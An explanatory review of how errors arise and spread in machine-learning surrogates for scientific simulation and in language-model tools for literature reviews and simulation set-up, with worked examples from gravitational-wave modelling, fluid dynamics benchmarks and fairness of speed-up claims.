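# Reliability and Oversight of AI in Scientific Simulation and Literature Mining

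## What the tools do and what counts as a failure

Scientific simulation uses computers to calculate how a physical system will behave. Literature mining uses software to find, sort and summarise published research. Machine learning now does part of both. Researchers train models to imitate simulation programs that take days or weeks to run. They also use large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to search databases, pick out relevant papers and copy facts from them into tables. The two kinds of tool have little in common technically, but both produce approximate results very quickly, and other scientists then build on them.

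A solver is a program that computes a system's behaviour from its equations, such as the flow of air over a wing. Solvers are often slow, and engineers may need to run them many times with different settings, for instance to find the wing shape with the least drag. Giacomini and Díez (2026), in *Surrogates for Physics-based and Data-driven Modelling of Parametric Systems*, describe the solver as a function that turns a list of input parameters μ into an output x(μ), and a surrogate as a faster function S for which S(μ) ≈ x(μ). For example, a neural network trained on a few thousand solver runs can serve as a surrogate that returns the drag of a wing in a fraction of a second. According to Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, a surrogate adds a layer of uncertainty between the inputs and the physical response. Berkeley Lab's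 *Surrogate Models*, an overview of the American laboratory's projects, covers applications to the cost of plant-based jet fuel, the formation of particles in high-energy physics and the growth of structure in the universe.

### One surrogate, from solver runs to a published result

Gravitational-wave astronomy is a well-documented example. Two black holes that spiral together and merge send out ripples in space-time, which the LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA detectors record. Astronomers infer the masses and spins of the black holes by comparing the recorded signal with predicted signals, called waveforms, for a very large number of possible pairs. The solver is a numerical-relativity code, which computes a waveform by solving Einstein's equations for the merging pair. One run takes weeks on dozens of processor cores. *A Numerical Relativity Waveform Surrogate Model* (2017) introduced a surrogate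 that takes about 50 milliseconds on a single core, which cuts computing time by a factor of roughly a hundred million.

Varma, Field and colleagues (2019) built its successor, NRSur7dq4, in *Surrogate models for precessing binary black hole simulations with unequal masses*. The total mass only rescales the signal, so seven numbers describe a pair of black holes: the ratio of the two masses and three components for each spin. The team used 1,528 solver runs, 574 of which they had computed for the purpose, with mass ratios up to 4 and spins up to 0.8, on a scale where 1 is the physical maximum. To place most of those 574, they drew 1,000 random points in the seven-dimensional space, chose the one farthest from its nearest already-chosen neighbour, and repeated the choice 370 times. This spreads the runs out where a purely random choice would leave gaps.

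Solver runs of this sort are reference data, meaning results that researchers use to train or test a surrogate. Reference data can also be measurements, such as thermometer readings for a climate model. Both kinds have errors. Close to the merger, the solver's spin readings become unreliable because the black holes' horizons distort. Varma and colleagues therefore used approximate equations to extend the spin values, and they warned that the extended values are unphysical and are only a convenience for fitting.

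Training then proceeds by compression and fitting. The team first viewed each waveform from a frame that turns with the orbit, where the signal varies slowly, and split it into simpler pieces. For each piece, a standard matrix method (singular value decomposition) yields a small set of basis curves that can rebuild all the training examples to within a chosen tolerance. A second algorithm picks an equal number of moments in time, T₁ to Tₙ, such that the values at those moments fix the whole curve. What remains is to fit a formula for how each value depends on the seven parameters, λ. In the notation of Ravishankar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *NRSur7dq4v2*, which describes an improved version of the model, the surrogate's prediction for one piece is

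X_S(t; λ) = Σⱼ X_fit(Tⱼ; λ) Bⱼ(t),

where the Bⱼ are curves derived from the basis and do not depend on λ. A user who asks for a new pair of black holes triggers only the evaluation of the fits and the sum. A companion model supplies the rates at which the orbit and spins change, and the program adds these up step by step over 238 moments.

Researchers fit a surrogate to one set of runs, the training data, and test it on runs they held back from the fit, the test data. *Reduced Order and Surrogate Models for Gravitational Waves* (2021) describes how Varma and colleagues used the same 1,528 runs for both. They divided the runs at random into 20 groups of about 76, built a trial surrogate from 19 of the groups, and compared its waveforms with the solver's for the group left out. They repeated this until each group had been left out once. They measured the error as a mismatch, which is zero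 for identical waveforms. The 95th percentile of the mismatch stayed below about 0.008 for pairs of between 50 and 200 solar masses, and the team judged the surrogate's errors comparable to the solver's.

That test is an example of verification, which means checking that a model correctly solves or reproduces the equations it is meant to represent. Validation means checking that a model agrees with the real world well enough for a stated use, for example by comparing a predicted waveform with the signal a detector recorded. Engineering bodies publish formal guidance on both. A surrogate can pass verification and fail validation, because if it reproduces a solver exactly, it also reproduces the solver's errors about the real world.

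Researchers now use NRSur7dq4 routinely, and they used it near its limits to study a 2025 discovery. In *GW231123*, Abac, Abouelfettouh and colleagues (2025) reported a merger with a total mass of 190 to 265 suns, from a signal that lasted about a tenth of a second. The spins they inferred, around 0.9 and 0.8, lie at or beyond the edge of the model's training runs. *Analysis of GWTC-3 with fully precessing numerical relativity surrogate models* (2023) notes that users can extrapolate the model to spins of 1 and mass ratios of 6.

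Abac and colleagues analysed the signal with five waveform models, including NRSur7dq4, and the results disagreed more than for any earlier signal of moderate or greater strength. They then compared all five models with 1,123 numerical-relativity runs, some with spins as high as 0.95. NRSur7dq4 performed best overall, but in about 10% of the 98 cases with spins above 0.8, its mismatch exceeded 0.0028, the team's conservative limit for errors too small to bias the result. In trials on simulated signals, they also found configurations where all five models might give misleading results. Because they had no model of the errors themselves, they gave the five sets of results equal weight and reported the combination. This widens the stated uncertainty to reflect the models' disagreement, but it cannot correct an error that all five share.

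### One literature review, from search to synthesis

A systematic review aims to find every study relevant to a question and combine the results by a stated method. It generally takes a year or more, much of it spent on screening, or deciding which papers from a search belong in the review. In *SciLitBench*, Zabaleta and Lin (2026) used language models to help take a real review, on automating literature reviews, through its stages and published the counts.

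| Stage | What went in | What people read | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Three databases | Not applicable | 42,981 records |
| Title and abstract screening | 42,981 records | 2,000 records at the start, 4,165 machine inclusions, 500 machine exclusions | 1,819 relevant records |
| Full-text screening | 1,012 papers | 200 papers at the start, 785 machine inclusions | 888 papers |
| Data extraction | 888 papers | All 888 papers | 16,777 data elements |

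At the first screening stage, the researchers labelled 2,000 records by hand and used them to compare models and prompts. They wanted a combination that found every relevant record in the test portion (perfect recall), and they accepted many false alarms in return. They then used that combination to sort the remaining 40,981 records. People reread every record it marked as relevant and threw out more than half. Of the 36,816 records it excluded, they checked only a random sample of 500. The researchers obtained full texts for only 1,012 of the 1,819 relevant records, and screened those in a similar way.

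Data extraction means copying facts and numbers from papers into a structured table. Researchers filled in six fields for each of 888 papers, including publication year and stated limitations, then compared the answers of 22 language models with their own table. The models got the year right 97% of the time, but the strongest model recovered only 30% of the evaluation results that the researchers had recorded.

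Zabaleta and Lin's benchmark ends at the table. *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) presents TrialMind, a pipeline for clinical reviews that continues to the synthesis. A language model writes the database queries, scores each paper against the review's criteria and extracts the results, with pointers to the source that a user can inspect. The software then standardizes the numbers and pools them in a meta-analysis, a weighted average across studies. *meta-pipe* (2026) describes a ten-stage system that also drafts the manuscript and requires human approval at critical points, but the paper reports no validation data.

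Each stage can only work with what the previous stage passes on. TrialMind's searches found on average 78% of the studies included in published reviews, far more than the simpler methods in the comparison. *PARIS* (2026) points out that a record missed at retrieval cannot be recovered at synthesis, so the later stages could not use the other 22%.

### Three kinds of failure

The simplest failure is a wrong output, such as a waveform with the wrong shape or a sample size of 120 copied as 210. A tool can score well on tests and still make such errors. The tests of NRSur7dq4 most directly limit the error over a whole waveform, and Ravishankar and colleagues point out that this still allows larger errors concentrated in a short stretch. The merger and its aftermath are one such stretch. They are hard to model, and they make up most of the detected signal for very heavy pairs like GW231123. When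 the team modelled that part separately, estimates of the final black hole's mass and spin improved by factors of roughly 3 to 10, which showed that the old model had a weakness within its approved range.

A tool can also give a correct output that someone uses outside its valid range. A waveform that is accurate for spins of 0.8 is only a guess when an astronomer uses it for spins of 0.95, and an effect size correctly copied from a trial in adults may not apply to children. Inputs that differ from the training data in ways that matter for the prediction, such as a heatwave hotter than any in a weather surrogate's training record, are called out-of-distribution. Outputs for these inputs look the same as any others, and they are not always wrong. Varma and colleagues tested their surrogate at mass ratios up to 6, well past its training limit of 4, and found that it still worked well. They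 could check it against solver runs, but that check does not cover a user who extrapolates in some other direction.

Another failure is a wrong output that nobody checks before others build on it. Even a careful team may leave such errors behind. To their credit, Zabaleta and Lin checked a sample of 500 machine exclusions from their review and published the result. They found 2 relevant records, a rate of 0.4%, which they reasonably call low. At that rate, the full 36,816 exclusions would include about 150 relevant records, compared with the 1,819 that the review kept. Because this estimate rests on only two cases, the true number could plausibly be 20 or 500.

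An error can travel from a tool into accepted science by four routes:

- Growth within a simulation: when a program feeds a surrogate's output back in as its next input, a small error at one step becomes part of the starting point for the next.
- Selection of candidates: a researcher who ranks thousands of possible materials by predicted quality and keeps the top few will tend to keep those that the surrogate overrates.
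- Pooling of extracted data: one wrongly copied number enters a meta-analysis and shifts the average that doctors or officials then read.
- Citation by later papers: authors repeat a finding, or a reference that does not exist, without going back to the source.

### Speed and the checking bottleneck

Solvers and human reviewers make mistakes too. Bann, Lowther and colleagues (2025) note in *Why can't Epidemiology be automated (yet)?* that people make errors when screening papers, and count this as a reason to automate. But a fast tool raises the ratio of results to checks. If a tool with error rate e produces N results, and people check C of them at random and correct the errors they find, about e × (N − C) errors remain. With an error rate of 1% and 500 checks, about 5 errors remain in a batch of 1,000 results and about 995 in a batch of 100,000, even though the tool is equally accurate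 in both cases.

In simulation, producing results is far faster than checking them. At 50 milliseconds per waveform, one processor core produces about 1.7 million a day, while checking a single one with a fresh solver run takes weeks. Literature work is heading the same way. Bann and colleagues cite a 2025 study whose authors claimed that Otto-SR, an LLM-based system that carries out review tasks on its own, had taken two days to reproduce and update an issue of Cochrane reviews, the standard collection of systematic reviews in medicine. The same work would take one person about 12 years by conventional methods. If the claim holds, the bottleneck moves from producing a review to establishing that it is right.

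People can use the time these tools save to check the output. In a pilot study by Wang and colleagues, experts who worked with TrialMind screened papers in 44% less time and found more of the relevant ones. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* reports that several evaluations relied on models to assess their own extracted data, but *PARIS* cites evidence that language models favour their own outputs when they act as judges. Zabaleta and Lin used a language model to grade open-ended answers, but they first calibrated it on 100 papers, with 29,724 labelled grading decisions.

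## Where errors enter a simulation and how they grow

A surrogate can be wrong because its reference data were wrong, because the training runs missed part of the problem, because the fitting procedure optimized the wrong thing, or because a user applied it to a case unlike any in training. These errors can grow during a long simulation. Language models now write input files for the solvers that supply the reference data, so errors can also enter before those data are produced.

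### From reference data to prediction

A surrogate learns the mistakes in its reference data. Weather surrogates such as GraphCast and Pangu-Weather learn from reanalyses, which are reconstructions of past weather that combine observations with the output of a conventional forecasting model. Wilke (2026) points out in *Instrumented data for causal scientific machine learning* that these surrogates match operational forecasts on the usual scores but inherit the structural assumptions of the reanalysis. Testing against held-out years of the same reanalysis cannot reveal errors caused by those assumptions, because the test data contain the same errors.

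Reference data also depend on unreported settings. Zhang, Felix and colleagues (2026) recomputed parts of 15 recent materials science studies to build *CompMat-Bench*, a test for AI agents. Their results sometimes differed from the published values, mostly because the papers had left out some inputs and the team had to choose its own. A surrogate trained on many such papers would learn a mixture of incompatible choices.

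Even accurate reference data leave gaps. Giacomini and Díez note that the effort of covering a parameter grid grows exponentially with the number of parameters. For the black-hole surrogate NRSur7dq4, ten values of each of the seven parameters would take 10 million solver runs. Its builders had 1,528, equivalent to fewer than three values per parameter (2.85⁷ ≈ 1,528). They still got good results, partly because the waveforms vary smoothly, but the runs left a gap at the high spins that mattered for GW231123. Coverage is less orderly in materials science. *Artificial Intelligence in Materials Science and Engineering* (Peivaste, Belouettar and colleagues, 2026) describes the data as often sparse and unevenly distributed across chemistries and structures. Test data from the same database have the same gaps, so a good average score is weak evidence that a model is accurate in them.

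The training objective can add an error of its own, even when the data are complete. Many surrogates learn by minimising the mean squared error. Suppose that the input to a storm surrogate is too coarse to settle whether the peak wind will be 20 or 40 metres per second, and that both are equally likely. A prediction of 30 has a mean squared error of 100, while a prediction of either 20 or 40 has one of 200. Training therefore favours 30, a value that never occurs. In general the best prediction under squared error is the average outcome Y given the input X, and its spread follows from a standard identity:

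Var(E[Y | X]) = Var(Y) − E[Var(Y | X)].

The predictions vary less than reality, and the difference is exactly the variation that the input does not determine. Weather surrogates that learn this way therefore smooth out extremes.

Finally, a user can supply an input outside the range of the surrogate's training data. Wilke gives the example of fluid surrogates that are trained on a fixed range of Reynolds numbers and break down outside it. The Reynolds number compares a flow's inertia with its viscosity, and a flow can change character as the number rises. For example, the wake behind a cylinder is steady at a Reynolds number of 40 but sheds vortices regularly at 100. A surrogate trained only on steady wakes may well predict a smooth, plausible but wrong steady wake at 100. Builders can fill known gaps with more solver runs, but they cannot anticipate every input a user will supply.

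### How error grows in a rollout

Many surrogates predict only a short step ahead, so longer predictions require a rollout, in which the surrogate runs repeatedly and each run starts from the output of the one before. A surrogate that predicts the weather six hours ahead must run 40 times to produce a ten-day forecast. NRSur7dq4's companion model for the orbit and spins also uses a short rollout.

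Let F be one step of the solver and xₖ its state after k steps, so that xₖ₊₁ = F(xₖ). The surrogate S starts from the same state and produces yₖ₊₁ = S(yₖ). Suppose that a single surrogate step from a correct state is wrong by at most ε, and that S multiplies the difference between any two states by at most L. The error eₖ = |yₖ − xₖ| then obeys

eₖ₊₁ ≤ |S(yₖ) − S(xₖ)| + |S(xₖ) − F(xₖ)| ≤ L eₖ + ε.

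The first term is the old error, which the surrogate has stretched or shrunk, and the second is the new error from this step. Starting from e₀ = 0 and applying the inequality n times gives

eₙ ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹) = ε(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1),

or nε when L = 1. The table works this out for two surrogates, one with a one-step error of 0.1% and one that is ten times more accurate.

| L | Bound after 100 steps, ε = 0.1% | Steps until the bound reaches 10%, ε = 0.1% | Same, ε = 0.01% |
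|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2% | Never | Never |
| 1 | 10% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1.05 | About 260% | 37 | 81 |

A one-step test measures ε but not L, so two surrogates with the same excellent test score can have error bounds of 10% and 260% after 100 steps. Improving one-step accuracy also helps much less when L exceeds 1. At L = 1, cutting ε tenfold allows ten times as many steps for the same error bound, but at L = 1.05 it only raises the number from 37 to 81.

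The bound describes the worst case. If L = 1 and the one-step errors point in random directions, they partly cancel, and the typical total after 100 steps is about 1% instead of 10%, though a constant bias would not cancel. The bound also assumes that L holds throughout the rollout. Once the surrogate drifts into states unlike its training data, it may amplify errors much faster, which is one way a molecular simulation can run normally for thousands of steps and then fly apart.

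In a chaotic system, small differences grow on average, whichever program computes them, so an accurate surrogate must reproduce that growth. If they grow by 5% per step, two runs of the solver itself that start one part in 10¹⁶ apart, about the size of a rounding error, would disagree completely after about 755 steps. A surrogate cannot reasonably be expected to follow the solver's trajectory beyond that point, so researchers instead compare long-run statistics, such as averages, variability and the frequency of extremes.

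Checking whether a simulated flow has settled still requires choosing the right statistics. *CFD Forge* (Oza, Johnson and Barati Farimani, 2026) describes a solver run of turbulent flow around a cube that finished normally with a settled average drag, although the sideways forces were still swinging more and more widely. Anyone who looked only at the average drag would have taken statistics from a flow that had not yet settled.

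### Training remedies for instability

The most direct remedy is to train on rollouts. Developers run the surrogate for m steps and add up the squared errors at all of them, instead of scoring only one step. A surrogate that amplifies its errors then gets a larger total because its later errors are larger. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast first on single six-hour steps and then on chains of up to 12 steps, or three days.

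Training on rollouts takes m evaluations per example, and the computer must store or recompute the intermediate results of all of them to work out how to adjust the model. In a chaotic system the adjustments become erratic, because the effect of a small change at the start grows by a factor of about 130 over 100 steps at L = 1.05. A less demanding variant runs the whole chain but adjusts the model only for the last step. With both methods, a more distant target is harder to predict from the input, so a squared-error objective favours predictions closer to the average. Part of any gain in long-range accuracy may therefore come from smoother predictions, and a fair comparison should report their variability as well as their error.

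Another remedy is to add random noise to the training inputs but not to the targets, so that the surrogate learns to recover from slightly wrong states. A linear surrogate shows why this works. Suppose that a true step multiplies a small deviation by a, that such deviations have a standard deviation of s in the training data, and that the noise has a standard deviation of σ. The least-squares fit multiplies deviations by

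a · s² / (s² + σ²).

With σ = 0.01, the fit loses only 0.01% of its strength in a direction where the data vary widely (s = 1), but about 99% in a direction where they barely vary (s = 0.001). The noise therefore suppresses drift into unfamiliar states and barely changes familiar behaviour. But if the developers raise σ to 0.1, the loss in the familiar direction rises to about 1%, ten times the one-step error in the example above. Noise also suppresses fine eddies and other small real features, because the formula shrinks any small variation, whether it is real or an error.

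Developers can also build a conservation law into the surrogate. A model that creates 0.1% too much mass at each step will have about 10% too much after 100 steps. If the surrogate predicts the flow between neighbouring cells instead of the amount in each cell, whatever leaves one cell enters the next, so the total stays right however poor the individual predictions are. The mass can still end up in the wrong place. The developers must also state the law correctly. Oza and colleagues point out that in a changing flow, mass balances only if one counts the change in the amount stored. A surrogate that forced inflow to equal outflow at every moment would therefore get such a flow wrong.

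None of these remedies helps if the solver runs behind the reference data were set up wrongly.

### Errors made before the solver starts

A solver needs input files that describe the geometry, the mesh (the grid of cells on which it computes), the boundary conditions and the numerical settings. A typical simulation in OpenFOAM, a widely used open-source program for fluid dynamics, needs six or seven files totaling 300 to 600 lines. An AI agent (a language model that can use software tools) can now write these files from a short description, run the solver, read the error messages and try again.

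Error messages catch only some mistakes. *Reliability by Architecture* (2026) lists four recurring failures: inputs that the solver cannot accept, valid parts that make no physical sense together, repairs that break something that used to work, and errors that remain when the run completes. *PhyNiKCE* (2026) warns that an agent looking for a template for uniform turbulence may retrieve a cyclone case because the descriptions use similar words. *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows* (2026) found that agents used OpenFOAM's error logs well but struggled with errors that the logs did not show, such as an obstacle that the mesh did not represent properly.

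Quantum chemistry has the same problem. In *El Agente Gráfico* (2026), a language model wrote its own code to find the stable shape of some molecules, but left out the check for imaginary frequencies. An imaginary frequency means the molecule would lower its energy by changing shape, so the structure is not stable. The researchers did this run only once. *El Agente Quntur* (2026) also reports that errors in geometry and input files spread silently through the work of Claude Code, a general coding agent, though the researchers were comparing it with their own system.

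FoamBench, the OpenFOAM part of the *CFDLLMBench* test suite (Somasekharan, Yue and colleagues, 2025), provides the clearest count of runs that finished but were wrong. It has 110 basic cases, all variations on 11 official tutorials, and 16 advanced cases that experts built by hand. An agent succeeds if the solver runs and the result has a normalised mean squared error of at most 10% against a reference run. This threshold is generous, because a squared error of 10% corresponds to a typical error of about 32% of the quantity's size.

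The best agent, Foam-Agent with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 92 of the basic cases to run, but only 37 were accurate enough. The other 55, or 60% of the finished runs, were physically wrong even by this generous standard. The average accuracy score implies that about 20 of the 55 received half marks, for squared errors between 10% and 30%, and the rest received none. On the advanced cases, 10 of 16 ran and 4 succeeded.

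Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and newer models do much better. Shi and Zhang (2026), in *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?*, gave the basic cases to Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, and also scored the computed fields against the reference. It passed 106 of 110 (96.4%) when they required it to read the relevant tutorial first, so at most four runs could have finished with wrong results. Without tutorials it passed 89. Shi and Zhang compare the 96.4% with 88.2% for a specialised agent, but Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result*, give 88.2% as the share of cases that ran. If that is right, the specialised agent's accuracy was at most 88.2%, and the gap may be wider than 8.2 percentage points.

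This is a real improvement, but the test favours the agent. The basic cases are variations on the tutorials it reads, and a practising engineer seldom has a worked example so close to the problem. Shi and Zhang list too much trust in the tutorial among the causes of failure. They ran each configuration once, and in some configurations the scores for execution and for accurate fields differed by roughly 20 points. *Towards LLM-enabled autonomous combustion research* (2026) reports that an agent called FlamePilot succeeded on 7 of the 16 advanced cases (43.8%), which have no matching tutorial.

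Qu and colleagues tested whether someone else could recompute an agent's results from its files. They gave an agent 30 tasks in urban wind simulation, such as comparing three cases that differ only in ground roughness. Complete and well-organised files earned up to 60 points, and the agent scored at least 60 on 28 of the tasks. It earned points for the numbers themselves on only 6. The other results may still have been physically correct, but in many cases nobody could tell because the reported values could not be traced to the raw output.

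The team then ran the same model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, inside a program that checks files and settings as the model works and sends errors back for repair. The number of tasks that earned credit for their numbers rose to 17, while average token use, the main cost of running a model, fell by 13%. Most of the gain came from tasks about the incoming wind and other boundary conditions, where a program can compare a setting directly with the instructions. The average score on the full flow simulations rose only slightly, from 67.4 to 68.6. The team tested only one model and ran each task once under each condition.

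In one of these tasks, the agent simulated the air over a city with three levels of heating, and its files passed all the automatic checks even though the physics was wrong. A second call to the language model, instructed to review the evidence, then found that the heat flow at the ground did not match the task. The agent corrected the boundary condition and reran all three simulations.

Writing inputs also appears to be the step AI agents do worst in computational materials science. In Zhang and colleagues' 94 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 77% of those that involved writing simulation inputs and at least 97% of those that involved analysing outputs or running lighter calculations. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 37% of the input tasks and about 80% of the others. The graders compared the input files with a reference without running them, so the study cannot show how many of the wrong files would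 have run to completion. It does show that agents built on different language models lack the same unwritten knowledge of the software. Two agents that agree on a setting may therefore both be wrong, just as five waveform models can share an error.

*LatticeMind* (2026) argues that even an agent pipeline that succeeds 90% of the time produces silent errors throughout a campaign of thousands of calculations using density functional theory, a standard quantum-mechanical method for materials. If a team trained a surrogate model on 10,000 such runs without noticing the failures, about 1,000 of the model's reference values would be wrong.

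Whether a language model can catch these errors seems to depend on how researchers ask it. Oza and colleagues replayed 36 recorded simulation states, some with altered diagnostics, and asked a model to judge them. On its own, the model accepted 12 of the 13 detectable faults in all three repeats. When fixed numerical checks made the decision, they accepted none of them. The two set-ups also used different prompts, so the checks may not explain the whole difference, but a simple rule without any language model gave the same verdicts as the checks.

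*AI CFD Scientist* (2026) reports a better result for a model that inspects images of the flow, which flagged 14 of 16 planted failures. It caught all 12 that involved missing files, values of the wrong size or faulty processing. The two it missed were among the four runs that had not settled, the same fault as in the flow around the cube.

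## Testing speed and accuracy claims fairly

Surrogates are usually promoted for their speed. Developers time a surrogate against an existing method, the baseline, and report that it runs perhaps a thousand times faster. This speedup is informative only if the two methods are about equally accurate, the baseline is a good solver for the problem, and the developers count the computing time used to produce the training data. The reported accuracy is informative only if the surrogate was trained without any information from the test cases.

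### How a large speed-up shrinks

Anyone can speed up a solver by running it on a coarser grid and accepting a larger error. Doing so could remove most of the speed-up reported for the Fourier neural operator (FNO), a widely cited surrogate for fluid flow and similar problems. The FNO's inventors reported that it took 0.005 seconds on a 256 by 256 grid, while the solver took 2.2 seconds, a speed-up of 440. But the solver's answer was more accurate. In two dimensions, halving the number of points along each side leaves a quarter of the points and usually allows time steps twice as long, so a run takes about an eighth of the time. Halving twice, to 64 by 64, would make the solver about 64 times faster and cut the speed-up from 440 to about 7.

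McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found the same factor of 7 by experiment. They used a different type of solver that needed a grid of only 7 by 7 cells, with several unknowns in each cell. The network still had an advantage in this comparison because it ran on a graphics processor (GPU) while the solver ran on a laptop.

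Comparing a neural network with a slow conventional solver inflates the network's speed-up. One team reported that its neural network solved Poisson's equation, which gives the pressure in many flow simulations, two to three times faster than the best existing software. That software took almost 20 seconds on a 256 by 256 grid, but McGreivy and Hakim solved a problem of the same size in 12 milliseconds with a standard direct method, which is very efficient for small problems.

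### The 2024 review of fluid-flow papers

Both cases come from McGreivy and Hakim's systematic review of papers that used machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow, or closely related ones, and compared its speed with a standard solver's. They searched the publications of 258 researchers and the papers that cited two key works, up to 1 April 2023, and kept 82 of 358 candidates. They excluded weather and climate models, as well as physics-informed neural networks (PINNs), which learn from the equations themselves and which researchers already knew to be slower than standard solvers at this task.

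Of the 82 papers, 76 claimed to beat the standard solver. McGreivy and Hakim checked these claims against two rules: the comparison must be at equal accuracy or equal running time, and the baseline must be an efficient method for the equation. When they were unsure, they usually gave the paper the benefit of the doubt. Even so, 60 of the 76 papers (79%) broke at least one rule, 2 were doubtful and 14 passed. By their ratings, 41 papers broke the first rule and 25 broke the second, including 6 that broke both.

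These ratings are the judgement of two people who also wrote the rules. To guard against mistakes, they emailed every paper's authors and received 15 responses about 23 papers. In six of the responses, authors disagreed with the ratings. The two raters changed six ratings based on the responses they received.

They also repeated the comparison for ten papers, mostly highly cited ones on simple one- and two-dimensional problems. They report that their baseline was at least 100 times faster than the original in nine cases and beat the machine-learning method in seven. The table shows six of the ten.

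| Method and problem | Original claim | Against the stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| FNO, two-dimensional flow | Up to 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| DeepONet, a substance carried along a line | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Physics-informed DeepONet, Burgers' equation | Up to 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Learned flow solver, two-dimensional flow | Up to 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
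| Learned discretisation, Burgers' equation | 4–8 times fewer unknowns | 2–4 times fewer unknowns |
| Neural solver, Poisson's equation | 2–3 times faster | About 1,000 times slower |

McGreivy and Hakim also looked for reporting bias, the tendency to publish good results and leave out bad ones. Of 232 abstracts that mentioned results, 220 mentioned only positive ones, 12 mentioned both positive and negative ones, and none mentioned only negative ones. In three papers from the main review, the abstract compared the method with a weak baseline although the paper contained a comparison with a stronger one.

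Their most interesting evidence comes from 60 PINN papers. The researchers in all 60 had run a standard solver to get reference data, so they almost certainly knew that it was faster. Only 7 of the papers reported this anywhere, 5 of them in the abstract, whereas 61 of the 76 papers that claimed a win put it in the abstract. The difference is partly due to selection, because a paper could only enter the group of 76 if it reported a speed comparison. But 7 out of 60 is still low, especially as most of the PINN papers were about making PINNs faster.

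### What later comparisons found

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, still call the review the most direct evidence of the problem. They did not repeat the count, so the 79% describes papers from before April 2023. They tried to reproduce one newer surrogate with its original code, and on every non-trivial case they found errors 1.8 to 40 times larger than its developers had reported. But when they tested their own version of the FNO on a standard problem, its error was only 60% to 70% of the published figure, so published results do not always overstate accuracy.

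They also found that the choice of benchmark can determine which model performs better. In published results, the FNO beat another network, U-Net, on every task in one benchmark suite, 43% of tasks in another and 20% in a third. A developer who reports only one suite can therefore mislead readers even if the baseline is fair.

*Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs* (Huang and Stuart, 2026) provides the main evidence against a wholly pessimistic reading. It compares an improved FNO with a solver suited to each of three problems, deliberately leaving out the computation needed for training. For a chaotic two-dimensional flow, the FNO was about ten times faster at the same error of around 1%, on both CPUs and GPUs. The solver has to take many small time steps in sequence, while the FNO covers a whole unit of time at once.

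For Darcy flow, the seepage of a fluid through porous ground, the surrogate did far more arithmetic than the solver but finished slightly faster on an ordinary processor and about ten times faster still on a GPU. Its speed advantage on this problem comes from how well neural networks suit modern hardware. The solver ran on a single processor core, so a parallel version might narrow the gap.

At high accuracy, the solvers outperformed the surrogates on all three problems. On Darcy flow, the surrogate's error fell roughly as N^(−0.30), where N is the number of training runs, so halving the error takes about ten times as much training data (2^(1/0.30) ≈ 10). The computing the solver needed grew roughly as its error to the power −1.8, so halving its error takes only about 3.5 times as much computing. The surrogate's error also seemed to level off at about 0.5%, whether the researchers added data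 or enlarged the network.

Together, these results suggest that well-built surrogates can run around ten times faster than good solvers when an error of about 1% is acceptable. That speedup is useful, but it is much smaller than the thousandfold speedups in some of the early papers, and it leaves out the time needed to train the surrogates.

### When a surrogate repays its cost

A surrogate may lose a single comparison, once its training counts, and still save time over thousands of runs. McGreivy and Hakim proposed that developers report how many runs this takes. Let C_data be the cost of the training data, C_train the cost of training, t the time of one solver run at the surrogate's accuracy, and s the speed-up over that run. The two methods cost the same after N runs if

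C_data + C_train + N t/s = N t,

which gives

N = (C_data + C_train) / (t (1 − 1/s)).

The speed-up s has little effect on N. Raising s from 10 to 1,000 changes the factor 1 − 1/s from 0.9 to 0.999, which lowers N by about 10% if the other computing requirements stay the same. The computation needed to produce the training data matters much more. Huang and colleagues point out that if each training run takes at least t, N must be larger than the number of training runs.

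Training runs usually take longer than t, because developers want accurate data. In the flow example above, a run on the 256 grid takes 64 times as much computing time as one on the 64 grid. With 1,000 such training runs and a speed-up of 7, N is about 75,000, not counting the time needed to train the model.

Huang and colleagues also recalculated the speed-up for the showcase application in the original FNO paper. It fell from 440 per run to about 1.5 when they included the time needed to generate data and train the model. Both figures use the slow, accurate solver as the baseline. If a solver could match the FNO's accuracy and run 63 times faster than that baseline, as the factor of 7 implies, the FNO would take roughly 40 times as long as the faster solver overall. This estimate is rough because it combines results from two analyses.

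Zhang, Marwah and colleagues (2026), in *Breakeven complexity*, based an experiment on the formula. They trained eight surrogates within fixed budgets, found the solver setting that matched each one's error with the least compute, and timed everything on the same kind of GPU. On simple flows and patterns in a square with repeating edges, surrogates could need hundreds of thousands of runs to break even, and some never did. On a harder problem, flow past several obstacles, most needed only a few thousand. Surrogates also broke even sooner when the researchers made a problem harder by adding dimensions, lengthening the simulation or raising the Reynolds number.

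This is more encouraging than McGreivy and Hakim's results because, on the obstacle flows, making the solver even 10% faster sharply increased its error, so it still needed a lot of compute at any useful accuracy. But the finding depends on the solver, and one that works well on coarser grids for these flows would raise the break-even point. The calculation also leaves out the compute used to pretrain the general-purpose models that some surrogates started from, on the grounds that it is shared across many users.

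Huang and colleagues found what looks like the opposite for Darcy flow. With 1,000 training runs, the break-even point rose from about 30,000 runs on a 64 by 64 grid to 900,000 on a 512 by 512 grid. The amount of training data limited the surrogate's accuracy, so the finer grid made it slower but no more accurate. The solver could therefore match its accuracy on a coarse grid. A harder problem makes the surrogate more worthwhile only if the solver also needs more time to match the surrogate's accuracy.

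Training the black-hole surrogate NRSur7dq4 clearly saves computing time overall. Astronomers need far more waveforms to analyse a single signal than the 1,528 solver runs used to build the surrogate, and they can reuse it for the next signal. *KernelOnet* (2026) reports a similar contrast on a smaller scale. Two surrogates saved enough time to offset their training after about 360 and 580 runs where the solver was slow, but could never do so where the solver took less than a third of a millisecond.

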